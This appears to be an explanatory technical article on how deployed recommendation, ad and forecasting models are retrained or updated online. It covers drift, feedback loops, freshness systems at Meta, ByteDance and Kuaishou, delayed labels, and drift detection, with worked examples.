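# Frequent retraining and online updating of deployed learning systems: drift and feedback loops

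## Retraining, online updating and drift: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model makes predictions using its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. In the simplest case, engineers train the model once on past examples, release it and leave the weights unchanged. But many deployed models, such as those that choose advertisements, videos and products, continue training on what their users do, so their weights may change within a day. This continued training is needed because the behaviour the models predict keeps changing, partly because the models themselves determine what users see.

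### Once round the loop

Take an online shop that shows each visitor a handful of items, and a model that predicts whether the visitor will click a given one. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, described the version that Google then used for search advertising, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. The input x is a long list of numbers called features, nearly all of them zero. A 1 marks something that is true on this occasion: the visitor has looked at outdoor gear today, or the item is a rain jacket. Each feature has a weight. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present and squeezes the sum into a probability:

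p = σ(w·x), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

Suppose three features are present, with invented weights of −3, 0.9 and 0.1. One of the features is a constant that is always present. The weights sum to −2, so the predicted chance of a click is 11.9%.

The shop computes this figure for every candidate item, ranks the candidates and shows the top few. In advertising, the figure also feeds the auction that sets prices, so both the figure and the resulting order of the ads must be accurate. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), a later account of Google's system, gives the example of two sellers competing for the query "yarn for sale", with estimated click rates of 15.3% and 10.4%.

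Then the visitor clicks (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and the system logs x and y together as a training example. The system has to wait a while before counting a non-click, because a click could still come. An outcome such as a purchase may be a delayed label, one that becomes known long after the prediction. Items that ranked too low to appear produce no training examples.

Next comes the weight update. The error is p − y, and training moves each weight a small step against it:

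w ← w − η(p − y)x,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, a click raises each of the three weights by 0.088, and the model would now put the same visitor and jacket at 15.0%. Had she not clicked, each weight would have fallen by 0.012 and the prediction to 11.5%. A click pushes harder than a non-click, but clicks are rarer, and if the true rate really is 11.9% the pushes cancel on average. If the true rate rises to 20%, they stop cancelling and the weights creep upwards. Repeated small corrections of this kind are how a model follows a changing world without anyone telling it that something has changed.

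Newer click models are neural networks, and most of their weights are in an embedding table, which holds a learned vector for each user, item or other identifier. The model that Anil and colleagues describe has billions of weights and trains on more than a hundred billion examples. It still learns from the error between predicted and observed clicks.

The loop is completed by a release, in which engineers, or more often an automatic process, copy the new weights to the machines that answer users. *GRAB* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the full loop for an advertising feed at the Chinese search company Baidu. When a user requests a page, the system matches, ranks and displays ads. One log records what the user was shown, and another records what the user did. The model trains on these logs, and new weights go live every hour. A system's freshness is the delay between a user's action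 and the moment the serving weights reflect it. Hourly releases can add up to an hour to the time that logging and training take, so a system that trains continuously may still serve stale weights.

### From never to every few minutes

Some models are never retrained after release. This avoids the work of retraining and is sensible when the right answer doesn't change. Click rates do change, and Anil and colleagues point out that a rate of 15.3% is not a fixed truth in the way that a correct translation is.

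Retraining from scratch is the simplest remedy. Engineers train a new model from random weights, either on a schedule or when accuracy drops, and replace the old model with it. They use a newer dataset, often everything collected so far. *Renate* (2023), which presents a software library for updating models, treats this as the gold standard for predictive performance. It also takes a lot of computation, because the new data are usually a small addition to a large dataset, and the model has to be trained on all of it again. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) describes retraining from scratch as current industry practice and notes that some large models already needed more than 10,000 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) for a single training run.

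A warm start instead continues training from the existing weights, on the new data alone or on old and new data together. This can save a good deal of computation, but it doesn't always. In the image-classification experiments in *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025), a warm start with no other changes was no faster than training from scratch and ended up less accurate.

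Online updating adjusts the deployed model in small steps as data arrive. Google's ads model trains on its logs once, in chronological order, and then continues with each new batch. Engineers can score the model's prediction on each example before training on it. This method, called progressive validation, lets them train on all the data and still measure accuracy on examples the model has not yet seen. Some recommendation systems now complete the update loop within minutes. The boundary between online updating and warm starts is blurry, because a warm start every hour on the last hour's logs is effectively online updating.

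### Continual learning and automated retraining

In research, "continual learning" means training one model on a sequence of new data or tasks while keeping what it learned earlier. People in industry sometimes use the term more broadly, for retraining and updating in general. The research usually assumes that the old data are no longer available, which would be an unusual restriction at an ad company. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues reviewed 77 continual-learning papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited how much past data the method could store, and more than half never mentioned how much computation it needed.

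Engineers who retrain a click model usually have the old logs but lack computing time. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars estimate that the disks to hold one large image collection cost about a fiftieth as much as training a big model on it once. *Neural Network Retraining for Model Serving* (2020) notes that continual-learning studies typically forbid access to old data and depend on a series of distinct tasks, whereas retraining has to produce one model that does well on old and new data together. A method that wins on the research benchmarks may therefore solve a problem these engineers don't have. The restriction on old data is real in other settings, such as a household robot that learns on the device because its pictures of someone's home should not be sent elsewhere.

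*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) contrasts continual learning, which prioritises retaining old knowledge, with the neighbouring field of streaming machine learning, which prioritises fast adaptation and lets old knowledge go. For the shop, forgetting last winter's habits does no harm until the next winter.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the data a deployed model meets. The usual definition goes through the joint distribution p_t(x, y), the probability at time t of meeting input x together with outcome y. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, say that drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if, for some x,

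p_t₀(x, y) ≠ p_t₁(x, y).

The joint distribution splits in two ways, as p(x)p(y|x) and as p(y)p(x|y), and the kinds of drift correspond to the parts that move.

In a change of inputs, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the shop runs a television campaign and many more first-time visitors arrive on phones. A given kind of visitor is still as likely as before to click a given item. *What Changed?* (2026) argues that the right response is to reweight the data or collect more, and that retraining wastes labels and can make the predicted probabilities less accurate. Cossu and colleagues argue, in effect, that a model may have learned only a rough approximation for visitors who used to be rare, and then needs updating even though the true relation has not changed. The two positions are close, since the old examples remain correct and the model needs more of the kind it had too few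 of.

A change in outcome rates alters p(y) but not p(x|y). Suppose a holiday brings in idle browsers who look in the logs exactly like the people who never clicked before, and the overall click rate halves from 4% to 2%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a click for any given input are the overall odds multiplied by p(x|click)/p(x|no click). That ratio has not changed, so every item's odds fall to about 49% of what they were. The jacket's click probability, for example, should fall from 11.9% to 6.2%. The model still ranks items correctly, but its probabilities are all too high, which affects an auction but not a simple list of recommendations. In the hand-worked model, lowering the constant feature's weight by 0.71 corrects every probability.

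Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), so the same input now leads to a different outcome. Gama and colleagues give the example of a man who reads property news while looking for a flat. He is interested in articles about homes but not in those about holiday cottages. Once he buys a place and starts planning a holiday, his interests reverse, though the articles have not changed. In the shop, visitors who look at outdoor gear stop clicking on rain jackets when the weather turns dry. Old examples are misleading after this kind of change, and a model that keeps averaging over them will keep making wrong predictions.

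These categories overlap. The arithmetic shows that the holiday crowd changed p(y|x) too, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the same point about changes in outcome rates generally. The terms are also used loosely. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, as do many other papers. Papers that use the narrow sense often call it "real drift" and use "virtual drift" for a change in the inputs.

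Operators can detect a change in p(x) from the requests alone, but they typically need labels to detect a change in p(y|x), according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). If the labels arrive late, they detect the change late. Drift can be abrupt, as when a shop redesigns its page overnight; slow, as when a fashion fades over months; or recurrent, as with rain.

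### Drift the model causes

Changes caused by weather, holidays and fashion would happen with or without the model. Other changes come from the model itself. If it ranks rain jackets low, few visitors see them, the log fills with examples of other products, and the next version trains on that log. The model has then changed the inputs it will learn from. It can also change the relation between inputs and outcomes, since people who see the same jacket on every visit may come to want it or tire of it. A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs affect the world, and through it the data on which the model is next trained or judged.

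*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, warns that live systems that update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour, which makes a model hard to assess before release. It separates direct loops, in which a model selects its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world. In its example of a hidden loop, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews. When one team improves the product system, people's clicks on the reviews change too, though neither team touched the other's code.

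The two kinds of drift can look alike from the log alone, and retraining is the natural response to both. Retraining the shop's model doesn't change the weather, but drift that came from the model may shift again once the new weights go live.

### Adapting with the weights frozen

A system can also adapt without any change to its weights. For example, a visitor who has just bought a rain jacket may stop clicking on rain jackets. If x contains nothing about purchases, this is concept drift, because the same input now leads to a different outcome. If x includes the feature "bought a rain jacket this month", the purchase changes the input, and weights that already reflect how earlier buyers behaved will give the right prediction for her immediately. Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends partly on which features the engineers chose to include.

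A model's inputs can also change much faster than its weights. Baidu deploys new weights hourly, but Chen and colleagues there cut the delay in synchronising a user's recent actions from minutes to seconds. The user's next request therefore includes the click she has just made, before the weights have been updated on it.

A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of weights, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. Running it repeatedly produces text. Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of existing text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

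Like any other model, such a model becomes outdated once training stops. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 did worse on articles from 2018 and 2019, mostly on proper nouns such as "Khashoggi" and on words that social change had introduced, such as "MeToo". Further training on the new articles cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10% for those two years but raised it by 5% for all the earlier ones, so the update made the model worse on average if every year counts equally.

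The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and put the news in the input. A search component retrieves a recent article and places it in the model's context, the text the model uses when it answers. The model keeps what it learned from earlier years because its weights don't change. But its old training limits how well it can use the article, and the article stops affecting its answers once it leaves the context, unless the system stores the text and supplies it again.

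## How recommendation and ad models are updated every few minutes

The model behind a large feed or ad system can take up several terabytes, and copying all of it to the machines that answer users can take hours. Yet several companies now use a user's click to update the weights on those machines within minutes. They do this mostly by sending a small part of the model at a time and accepting that the weights in use at any moment are a mixture of new and old. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in enough detail to trace a click through it.

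### From a click to a training example

When Monolith answers a request, it writes the features behind the prediction to one queue. The user's next actions, such as clicks or likes, go into another. A program called the joiner pairs the two records using a key unique to each request, because they may arrive out of order. The system keeps the original features because a user's features change all the time, and the model should be trained on the ones used to make the prediction.

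Someone may buy an item days after seeing it, and the features of every request that has no outcome yet would not fit in memory. The joiner therefore moves older features to disk and checks there when an action matches nothing in memory.

Most displays lead to nothing, so non-clicks can outnumber clicks by orders of magnitude. Monolith trains on only a sample of the non-clicks, which makes clicks look more common than they are. Suppose the true click rate is 2% and the system keeps one non-click in ten. Out of 1,000 displays, 20 clicks and 98 non-clicks remain, and the model learns a click rate of 17%. The odds of a click have become ten times too high. If r is the fraction of non-clicks kept, the remedy is to add ln r to the model's sum before squeezing it into a probability:

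p = σ(w·x + ln r).

Here ln 0.1 is −2.30, and the prediction returns to 2%. Monolith makes this correction when it serves predictions. Google's search-ads model makes it during training, by giving each remaining non-click a weight of 1/r, so each counts as ten. Anil and colleagues warn against keeping too small a fraction of non-clicks, because the large weights can make training unstable. They also discard some examples that add little, such as non-clicks the model already predicted confidently and ads so far down the page that the user probably never saw them.

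The finished examples go into a third queue, and the training machines read from it directly. A copy goes into storage for batch training, which is training on saved data. Engineers use batch training when they change the model's design and have to train it from scratch.

### Sending only what changed

Training and serving run on separate machines, and each group has its own copy of the weights. The serving machines must keep serving requests while new weights load, and receiving a whole new model alongside the old one would need twice the memory. In Monolith, nearly all the weights are in the embedding table, and each training example changes only the rows for the identifiers that appear in it. So the training machines track which rows have changed since the last transfer and send only those, about once a minute.

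Liu and colleagues work through the size of such a transfer. Suppose 100,000 identifiers change in a minute and each has an embedding of 1,024 numbers. At 4 bytes a number, one embedding takes about 4 KB, so the transfer comes to

4 KB × 100,000 ≈ 400 MB per minute.

A full copy of a 4-terabyte model would be ten thousand times as large.

The remaining weights are called dense because every example uses all of them. The system copies them to the serving model once a day, when traffic is low, so the serving model combines embeddings that are a minute or so old with dense layers that may be a day old. The ByteDance engineers say this is acceptable because dense weights change much more slowly than embeddings and they saw no noticeable loss of performance, but they report no experiment that varies how often the dense weights are updated.

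The embedding table also has to grow as new users and videos appear. Many systems map identifiers to a fixed number of rows, so unrelated users may share one. Monolith gives each identifier its own row, and saves memory by admitting only identifiers that have appeared often enough and deleting rows after a period of inactivity. A user who comes back after that period starts with a blank embedding.

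The engineers found that daily backups were enough, although they had expected that updating every minute would require equally frequent backups. With 1,000 machines holding the weights and a 0.01% chance that any one of them fails on a given day, one machine fails every ten days or so. If the service has 15 million daily users, each failure loses a day's updates for 15,000 of them.

### What fresher weights are worth

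To measure the benefit of frequent updates, Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then went through the last two in order, one slice at a time. For each slice, they copied the current weights to the serving model and scored that model on the slice before training on it. A comparison model stopped learning after the fifth day.

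They measured AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen click higher than a randomly chosen non-click. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. AUC depends only on the ordering, so it can't show whether all the probabilities are too high.

| Time between updates | AUC, online updating | AUC, batch training only | Difference |
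|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Most of the gain comes from updating the model at all. Shortening the update interval from five hours to one adds 0.12 points, and shortening it from an hour to half an hour adds 0.02, which is not far above the spread between runs. The shortest interval tested was 30 minutes, so the results don't directly support updating every minute.

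The same paper reports a live test on one of ByteDance's ads models, in which online updating improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. A gain that large is very hard to reconcile with the gain of less than half a point on the Criteo data, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the ads model's AUC had started near 79%, a 14% relative improvement would have taken it above 90%. The paper gives neither the starting AUC nor the age of the batch-trained model. Both tests favour online updating, but the size of the live gain is not reliable.

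Evidence from other companies suggests that delay can matter more than the Criteo test implies. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) measured what happened to a large Meta model when its serving weights fell behind. After seven hours the loss of accuracy exceeded 0.6%, about sixty times the 0.01% that Meta will accept. The paper measured accuracy by normalised entropy, which is the average penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened, divided by a constant.

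*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that internal tests at Twitter showed even a five-minute delay could be very damaging, but it gives no numbers. New ad campaigns appeared on Twitter every hour, and a model that hasn't been trained on data from a campaign has little information for predicting clicks on its ads.

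### One pass through the data, in order

A new model has to train on past events before it can keep up to date with live traffic. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google does this. The model first trains on billions of events collected over many months, which takes a couple of days on 64 to 256 of Google's own machine-learning chips. After that it only has to train on new events as they happen, and one to four chips are typically enough. Training then runs in cycles of, for example, an hour, and the system saves a complete copy of the weights at the end of each. If a machine fails partway through a cycle, the system reloads the last saved copy and repeats the cycle, so that no event is skipped or counted twice.

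Google's search-ads model can use progressive validation because it trains in a single chronological pass. Each prediction must be scored before the model trains on the outcome, as the rain jacket example shows. The model predicted an 11.9% chance that the visitor would click, and she did. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, here 2.13. After training on her click, the model would predict 15.0%, and the penalty would be only 1.90. Scoring after training would therefore make the model look more accurate than it is, by a large margin on rare items.

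The more common method is to set aside a random sample of examples for testing. A model can then be trained on Thursday's clicks and tested on Tuesday's, whereas a deployed model only predicts clicks that come after its training data. Progressive validation always tests on data later than the training data, and its score is more precise because every example contributes to it.

A second pass through the training data usually harms click models, although image-recognition models often make hundreds of passes. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) studied this at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*. Accuracy on new data rose throughout the first pass and fell sharply as soon as the second began. They call this the one-epoch phenomenon, an epoch being one pass through the data. They found it in Alibaba's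 production model, in a much simpler network and on two public datasets.

Rare identifiers seem to be the cause. The Alibaba experiments used about 10 million examples containing 22 million different identifiers, and a typical candidate item appeared only 11 times. When the researchers removed the item identifiers, the drop disappeared, but the model became less accurate than one that used them and trained once. A very low learning rate had much the same effect, with a similar loss of accuracy. Two standard remedies for overfitting, weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at every step) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), did not reduce the drop.

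Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the layers above the embedding table quickly learn to rely on a signal that is missing from new examples. In the first pass, these upper layers process each example before training has adjusted any embedding to it. By the second pass, the embedding of a rare item has already moved towards the outcome of that same example, which gives the outcome away. Their tests fit this explanation. At the start of the second pass, clicked and unclicked training examples suddenly became easier to tell apart from their embeddings, while nothing changed for the test examples. Continuing to train only the upper layers reproduced the drop, and continuing to train only the embeddings eased it.

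A year later Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, found a way to benefit from further passes. Their method, developed at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, keeps the upper layers but resets the embeddings to random values at the start of each pass, so the embeddings carry over nothing they learned about an example in an earlier pass. Two passes gave a higher AUC than one, by 0.7 to 4.6 points, for all five models they tested on two public datasets. In a nine-day live test AUC rose by 0.14% and revenue by 4.6%, and training on two weeks of data worked roughly as well as training on a month's. The method looks best suited to initial training on past data, because a model already following live traffic can't discard its embeddings without going back through the history to relearn them.

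### From six hours to a minute at Meta

Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company shortened the delay. In 2021 Meta's training machines worked continuously but published a full copy of the model only every few hours. Each serving machine stopped answering requests while it loaded the new copy, so Meta kept spare machines running to cover for it. The delay was three to six hours. Engineers cut it to one or two hours for some critical models, partly by having machines pass copies to one another and partly by making the copies smaller. Those models were only a few hundred gigabytes, but Meta's models have since grown to tens of terabytes.

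Meta then reduced the delay further by dropping engineers' assumption that all the weights behind a prediction should come from the same version of the model. Its experiments showed that for many recommendation models, fresh weights mattered more than consistent ones. A machine could keep serving users while new weights overwrote the old, and could run on a mixture of versions for half an hour or more. By 2023 Meta was publishing partial updates every 15 minutes, and the delay was between 10 and 30 minutes.

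Matam and colleagues explain how to choose what goes into a partial update. Monolith's rule of sending every changed row works if few rows change, but in the Meta model, training touched 58% of the model within ten minutes. Sending that much every ten minutes would add up to about three and a half times the model's size each hour, so QuickUpdate sends only 5% of the rows.

To choose which rows to send, the system uses a record that the training algorithm already keeps, which measures how strongly past examples have affected each row. Ranking rows by how much this record had changed since the last update worked best. In a test that sent 10% of the rows, this method recovered all of the accuracy gain from a full update. Ranking by the size of the record recovered only 70%, probably because rows that training adjusted heavily in the past still rank high after they have settled.

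Rows that QuickUpdate leaves out of its updates gradually become outdated, so it also sends a full copy of the model every six hours. On average, it transmits 43.6% of the model's size per hour, compared with 600% for sending a full copy every ten minutes, and it keeps the average accuracy loss within Meta's limit of 0.01%. These figures come from replaying recorded traffic.

In the same tests, a partly updated model predicted better than the old version. When new weights had replaced 30% of the old ones, the model had 54% of the accuracy gain, and at 70% it had 94%. This probably depends on both sets of weights coming from one continuous training run, in which ten minutes of learning change each embedding only a little. If the model were retrained from scratch, the new embeddings may not resemble the old ones, and there would be no reason to expect the old dense layers to work with them.

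Since 2024 Meta has sent each block of weights as soon as it changes, without waiting for the rest of the update or for a central signal to load it. The delay is now about a minute, and the fastest updates leave time for only basic checks before release.

Companies differ in how often they send updated dense layers. ByteDance's engineers considered once a day enough, while Meta reports that delays of tens of minutes are acceptable. QuickUpdate sends all the dense layers with every partial update, because they make up less than 1% of the model and leaving them out would save almost nothing.

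### Training on the serving machines

Even a partial update can take too long to send over the network. Kuaishou has reported a model of more than 200 terabytes, and sending a tenth of that over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes over 26 minutes. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding most of this traffic by training on the serving machines themselves. The team, from Hong Kong Baptist University and ByteDance, found that the CPUs in ByteDance's serving machines were never more than about 20% busy.

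Those machines have no room for a second full embedding table, so their system, LiveUpdate, stores a compressed correction to the existing one. Let W be the table, with a row of d numbers for each identifier. LiveUpdate leaves W alone and serves

W + AB,

where A has only k numbers per identifier and B is a small matrix shared by all of them. In one of their examples d is 16 and k can be as low as 3. Each row's correction then takes 3 numbers in place of 16. This works because the changes to different rows tend to lie along a few common directions. LiveUpdate adjusts k as it goes and keeps corrections only for the identifiers that come up most often. The extra memory comes to about 2% of the table.

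Each machine trains on requests and outcomes from the last ten minutes. The machines exchange their corrections periodically, and between exchanges two of them may give slightly different predictions for the same user. When several machines have changed the same row, the system keeps the version from the highest-numbered machine. Errors build up, so the main training machines send a full update every hour.

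On two public datasets and one from ByteDance, LiveUpdate's AUC was 0.04% to 0.24% higher than that of a system that sent every changed weight every ten minutes. LiveUpdate only approximates those full updates, but it could in principle do better because its corrections take effect sooner. However, it was still ahead for most of the two hours in a comparison that ignored transfer time. The tests ran on eight machines with recorded or synthetic traffic and no live users. The design is promising, but no results from its use in a live service have been published yet.

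### Outcomes that arrive late

Faster transfers don't help if the system has no record yet of what the user did. A click on an ad may come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad is shown. If the system waits a day to label each example, its training data are a day old. If it labels everything immediately, many future clicks go into training as non-clicks.

Twitter chose to label immediately. As Ktena and colleagues describe, every ad display entered training at once as a non-click. If the user later clicked, the same example entered again as a click. Take 1,000 displays with a true click rate of 10%. Training receives 1,000 non-clicks and then 100 clicks, so the rate in the data is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. In general a true rate p appears as

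b = p/(1 + p),

and solving for p gives the correction

p = b/(1 − b).

A b of 9.1% converts to a p of 10%. The system can let the model learn b and convert its output, or it can reweight the examples so that the model learns p directly. Reweighting gives each click a weight of 1 + p and each non-click a weight of (1 + p)(1 − p), using the model's current estimate in place of the unknown p. At 10%, the 100 clicks count as 110 and the 1,000 non-clicks as 990, so clicks again make up one-tenth of the total.

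For rare outcomes the distortion is small, since a true 1% appears as 0.99%. The correction also leaves the order of the ads unchanged, because a higher b always means a higher p. Yet in a week-long live test, with Twitter releasing new weights every ten minutes, both versions raised revenue per thousand ad requests by about 55% over uncorrected training. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so this figure is not a forecast of what Twitter would have earned. Another method matched both versions on stored data, but its training became unstable within two days of the live test.

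The formula assumes that all the clicks have arrived. Suppose a campaign has just started and only half of its eventual clicks have come in. Training has received 1,000 non-clicks and 50 clicks, so b is 4.8%, and the correction gives 5%, half the true rate. The error is worst for new campaigns, where freshness matters most. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the order in which the two labels arrive, and suggest time-dependent weights as a next step.

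With purchases the delays are much longer, and the correction needs a model of the delay itself. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe one now in use across Kuaishou's advertising system, where the aim is to predict whether a click will lead to a purchase or other desired action within 30 days. Each click enters training once, after a short wait (an hour by default), labelled by whether the purchase has happened yet. The model splits the chance of an early purchase into two factors:

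P(purchase within 1 hour) = P(purchase within 30 days) × F(1 hour),

where F(1 hour) is the share of eventual buyers who buy within the hour. If 1% of clicks lead to a purchase in the first hour and F is 40%, the 30-day rate is 2.5%. The early labels alone can't separate the factors, because a product that few people buy looks the same as one that people take their time over.

The system therefore learns F from purchases as they come in, which may follow clicks from weeks ago. Changes in the number of clicks can distort this estimate. If the shop ran a sale ten days ago and received three times its usual clicks, today's purchases will include about three times the usual number with a ten-day delay, even though customers are not taking longer to buy. TWICE allows for this by recording how many purchases it expected from past clicks of each age. Late purchases update only the delay model, and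 the main model learns only from recent clicks. Training the main model on late purchases as well reduced its accuracy.

On stored data from Criteo, TWICE closed 82% of the AUC gap between a model trained on the early labels alone and an ideal model given every outcome in advance. The method assumes that the delays within each group of similar ads stay roughly stable. If buyers suddenly took longer to purchase, the early labels would look like a fall in demand until enough late purchases had arrived to correct F.

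Kuaishou tested TWICE on 10% of its traffic for eight days, against a system that already corrected for delay in another way. Purchases and other conversions rose by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The ratio of predicted to observed conversions moved from 0.961 to 0.990, where 1 would be exact. Late labels delay evaluation as well as training, since progressive validation can't score a prediction until the outcome is known. TWICE completes an update in 29 minutes, but the researchers had to wait 30 days after the last click to compute the test results.

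## Deciding when to retrain and whether to release the new model

How soon a model needs retraining depends on how fast its predictions get worse without it, which varies widely. Within seven hours, the Meta model in the QuickUpdate paper had lost far more accuracy than its permitted limit, while some models that forecast shop sales work nearly as well after a year. Retraining also takes computing and staff time, and the new model may turn out worse than the old one. An operator therefore has to decide when to train a replacement, and then whether to release it.

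### How fast models decay

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure decay across several industries. They took 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at 4 hospital clinics and 2 weather series. On each they tested four standard kinds of model, namely a linear regression, a small neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees. For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random release date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. They then compared the later error with the error at release:

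E_rel = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ the release date and dT the model's age in days. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

Quality fell with age in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state how large a rise in error counts as degradation. The individual cases are more informative. Some models barely changed over several years, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. For some models, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. On one dataset, the neural network failed after a year, while the linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate.

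Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome and concluded that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can't fully explain, but this goes further than their evidence. If the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes stayed the same, a fixed model's expected error would too, whatever its age. A growing error therefore points to drift, perhaps too gradual to notice in a plot. The experiment does show that some models tolerate drift much better than others. Stock prices, a third of the datasets, probably illustrate this. A random forest (one of the two tree methods) predicts an average of outcomes from its training data, so it can't forecast a price above the highest one in its training year. If the stock keeps rising, the forest's error has to grow, whereas a linear model can follow the price upwards.

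Other measurements also show decay, though it is often slow. In *Dyport*, a benchmark for models that propose biomedical hypotheses, every model trained once on data up to 2015 got gradually worse when tested on data from 2016 to 2022.

The strongest evidence for not retraining a model comes from retail. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten models on daily sales of about 28,000 products at Walmart stores and weekly sales of about 15,000 products from online sellers, with each model covering all the products in a dataset. Zanotti varied the time between retrainings from one week to a full year and scored the forecasts over that year. With one exception, the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy even with no retraining. On the weekly data, moderately infrequent retraining gave more accurate forecasts than retraining every week. Forecasts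 of the range within which sales would fall lost more accuracy on the daily data, up to 5% or 6%.

Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand in both datasets and warns that it may not hold where demand is unstable. The inputs probably matter too. The models predict sales from recent sales, so a forecast can follow a rise in demand even if the weights don't change, much as the shop's click model could respond to a purchase through its features.

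Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. For a retailer of Walmart's size with daily data, Zanotti estimates that never retraining would lower the computing bill from about $750,000 to about $250,000. That saving is small for such a company, and slightly worse forecasts could cost it more in empty shelves and unsold food. The case for retraining less often is stronger where forecasts don't get worse at all. For the average product, that meant retraining every three to four weeks on the daily data and every eight to ten weeks on the weekly data.

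### What triggers a retraining

The simplest trigger is the calendar. A nightly or monthly schedule needs no monitoring, and it deals with every kind of drift sooner or later. But it also retrains the model when nothing has changed, and after a sudden change users may have to put up with bad predictions until the next date. The alternative is to retrain when a test suggests that something has changed, either in the model's accuracy or in its inputs. (Online updating needs no trigger, since the weights change all the time anyway.)

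*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes the general procedure for drift tests based on accuracy. The model predicts each new example, the system compares the prediction with the true outcome, and a statistic summarises recent errors. If the statistic crosses a threshold, the system retrains the model on stored recent examples.

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, is one of the most cited tests of this kind and is easy to follow by hand. Suppose the online shop has a second model that predicts whether a customer will send an order back. Once the shop knows what happened, each prediction counts as right or wrong. After i orders, p_i is the error rate so far, and

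s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

is its standard deviation, roughly the size of the fluctuations that chance alone would produce. DDM remembers the values p_min and s_min from the point where p_i + s_i was lowest. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) gives the two thresholds:

warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min,

drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose the low point came after 1,000 orders, 100 of them wrongly predicted. Then p_min is 10% and s_min is 0.95%, which puts the warning level at 11.9% and the drift level at 12.8%. The shop then makes returns free, customers change their habits, and the model starts getting 20% of orders wrong. The overall error rate rises slowly because the first 1,000 orders still count. If the errors arrive at a steady pace, p_i + s_i reaches the warning level after about 110 more orders and the drift level after about 240. At the warning level, as *Learning under Concept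 Drift* describes, DDM starts building a new model while the old one keeps making predictions. At the drift level, the new model replaces the old one and the counts start again.

A long quiet period makes DDM slower to detect a change. If the low point had come after 10,000 orders, the same change would have taken about 640 orders to reach the drift level. Some later detectors avoid this by using only a window of recent predictions. Another variant measures the distance between successive errors. Khan and Sadaoui recommend it for gradual changes, though noise in the data causes more false alarms. All of these methods need true outcomes, so if the shop allows 30 days for returns, the alarm may come a month late.

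### Why input alarms mislead

A test on the inputs can run immediately, because it needs no outcomes. It compares the inputs arriving now with those from the time of training. One common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_now(x) ln(p_now(x)/p_ref(x)),

where p_now and p_ref are the current and earlier distributions, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. D is zero if the two are identical.

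Suppose that 20% of the shop's visitors used phones when the click model was trained, and that 50% do now. Counting only the type of device, D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.22. With thousands of visitors, any reasonable test would raise an alarm. Yet if the model already predicts well for phone users, its accuracy hasn't suffered. Now suppose that the mix of visitors stays the same, but dry weather makes them less interested in rain jackets. D is zero, so the test raises no alarm even though the predictions are wrong. No test on the inputs can catch this concept drift, because the inputs haven't changed.

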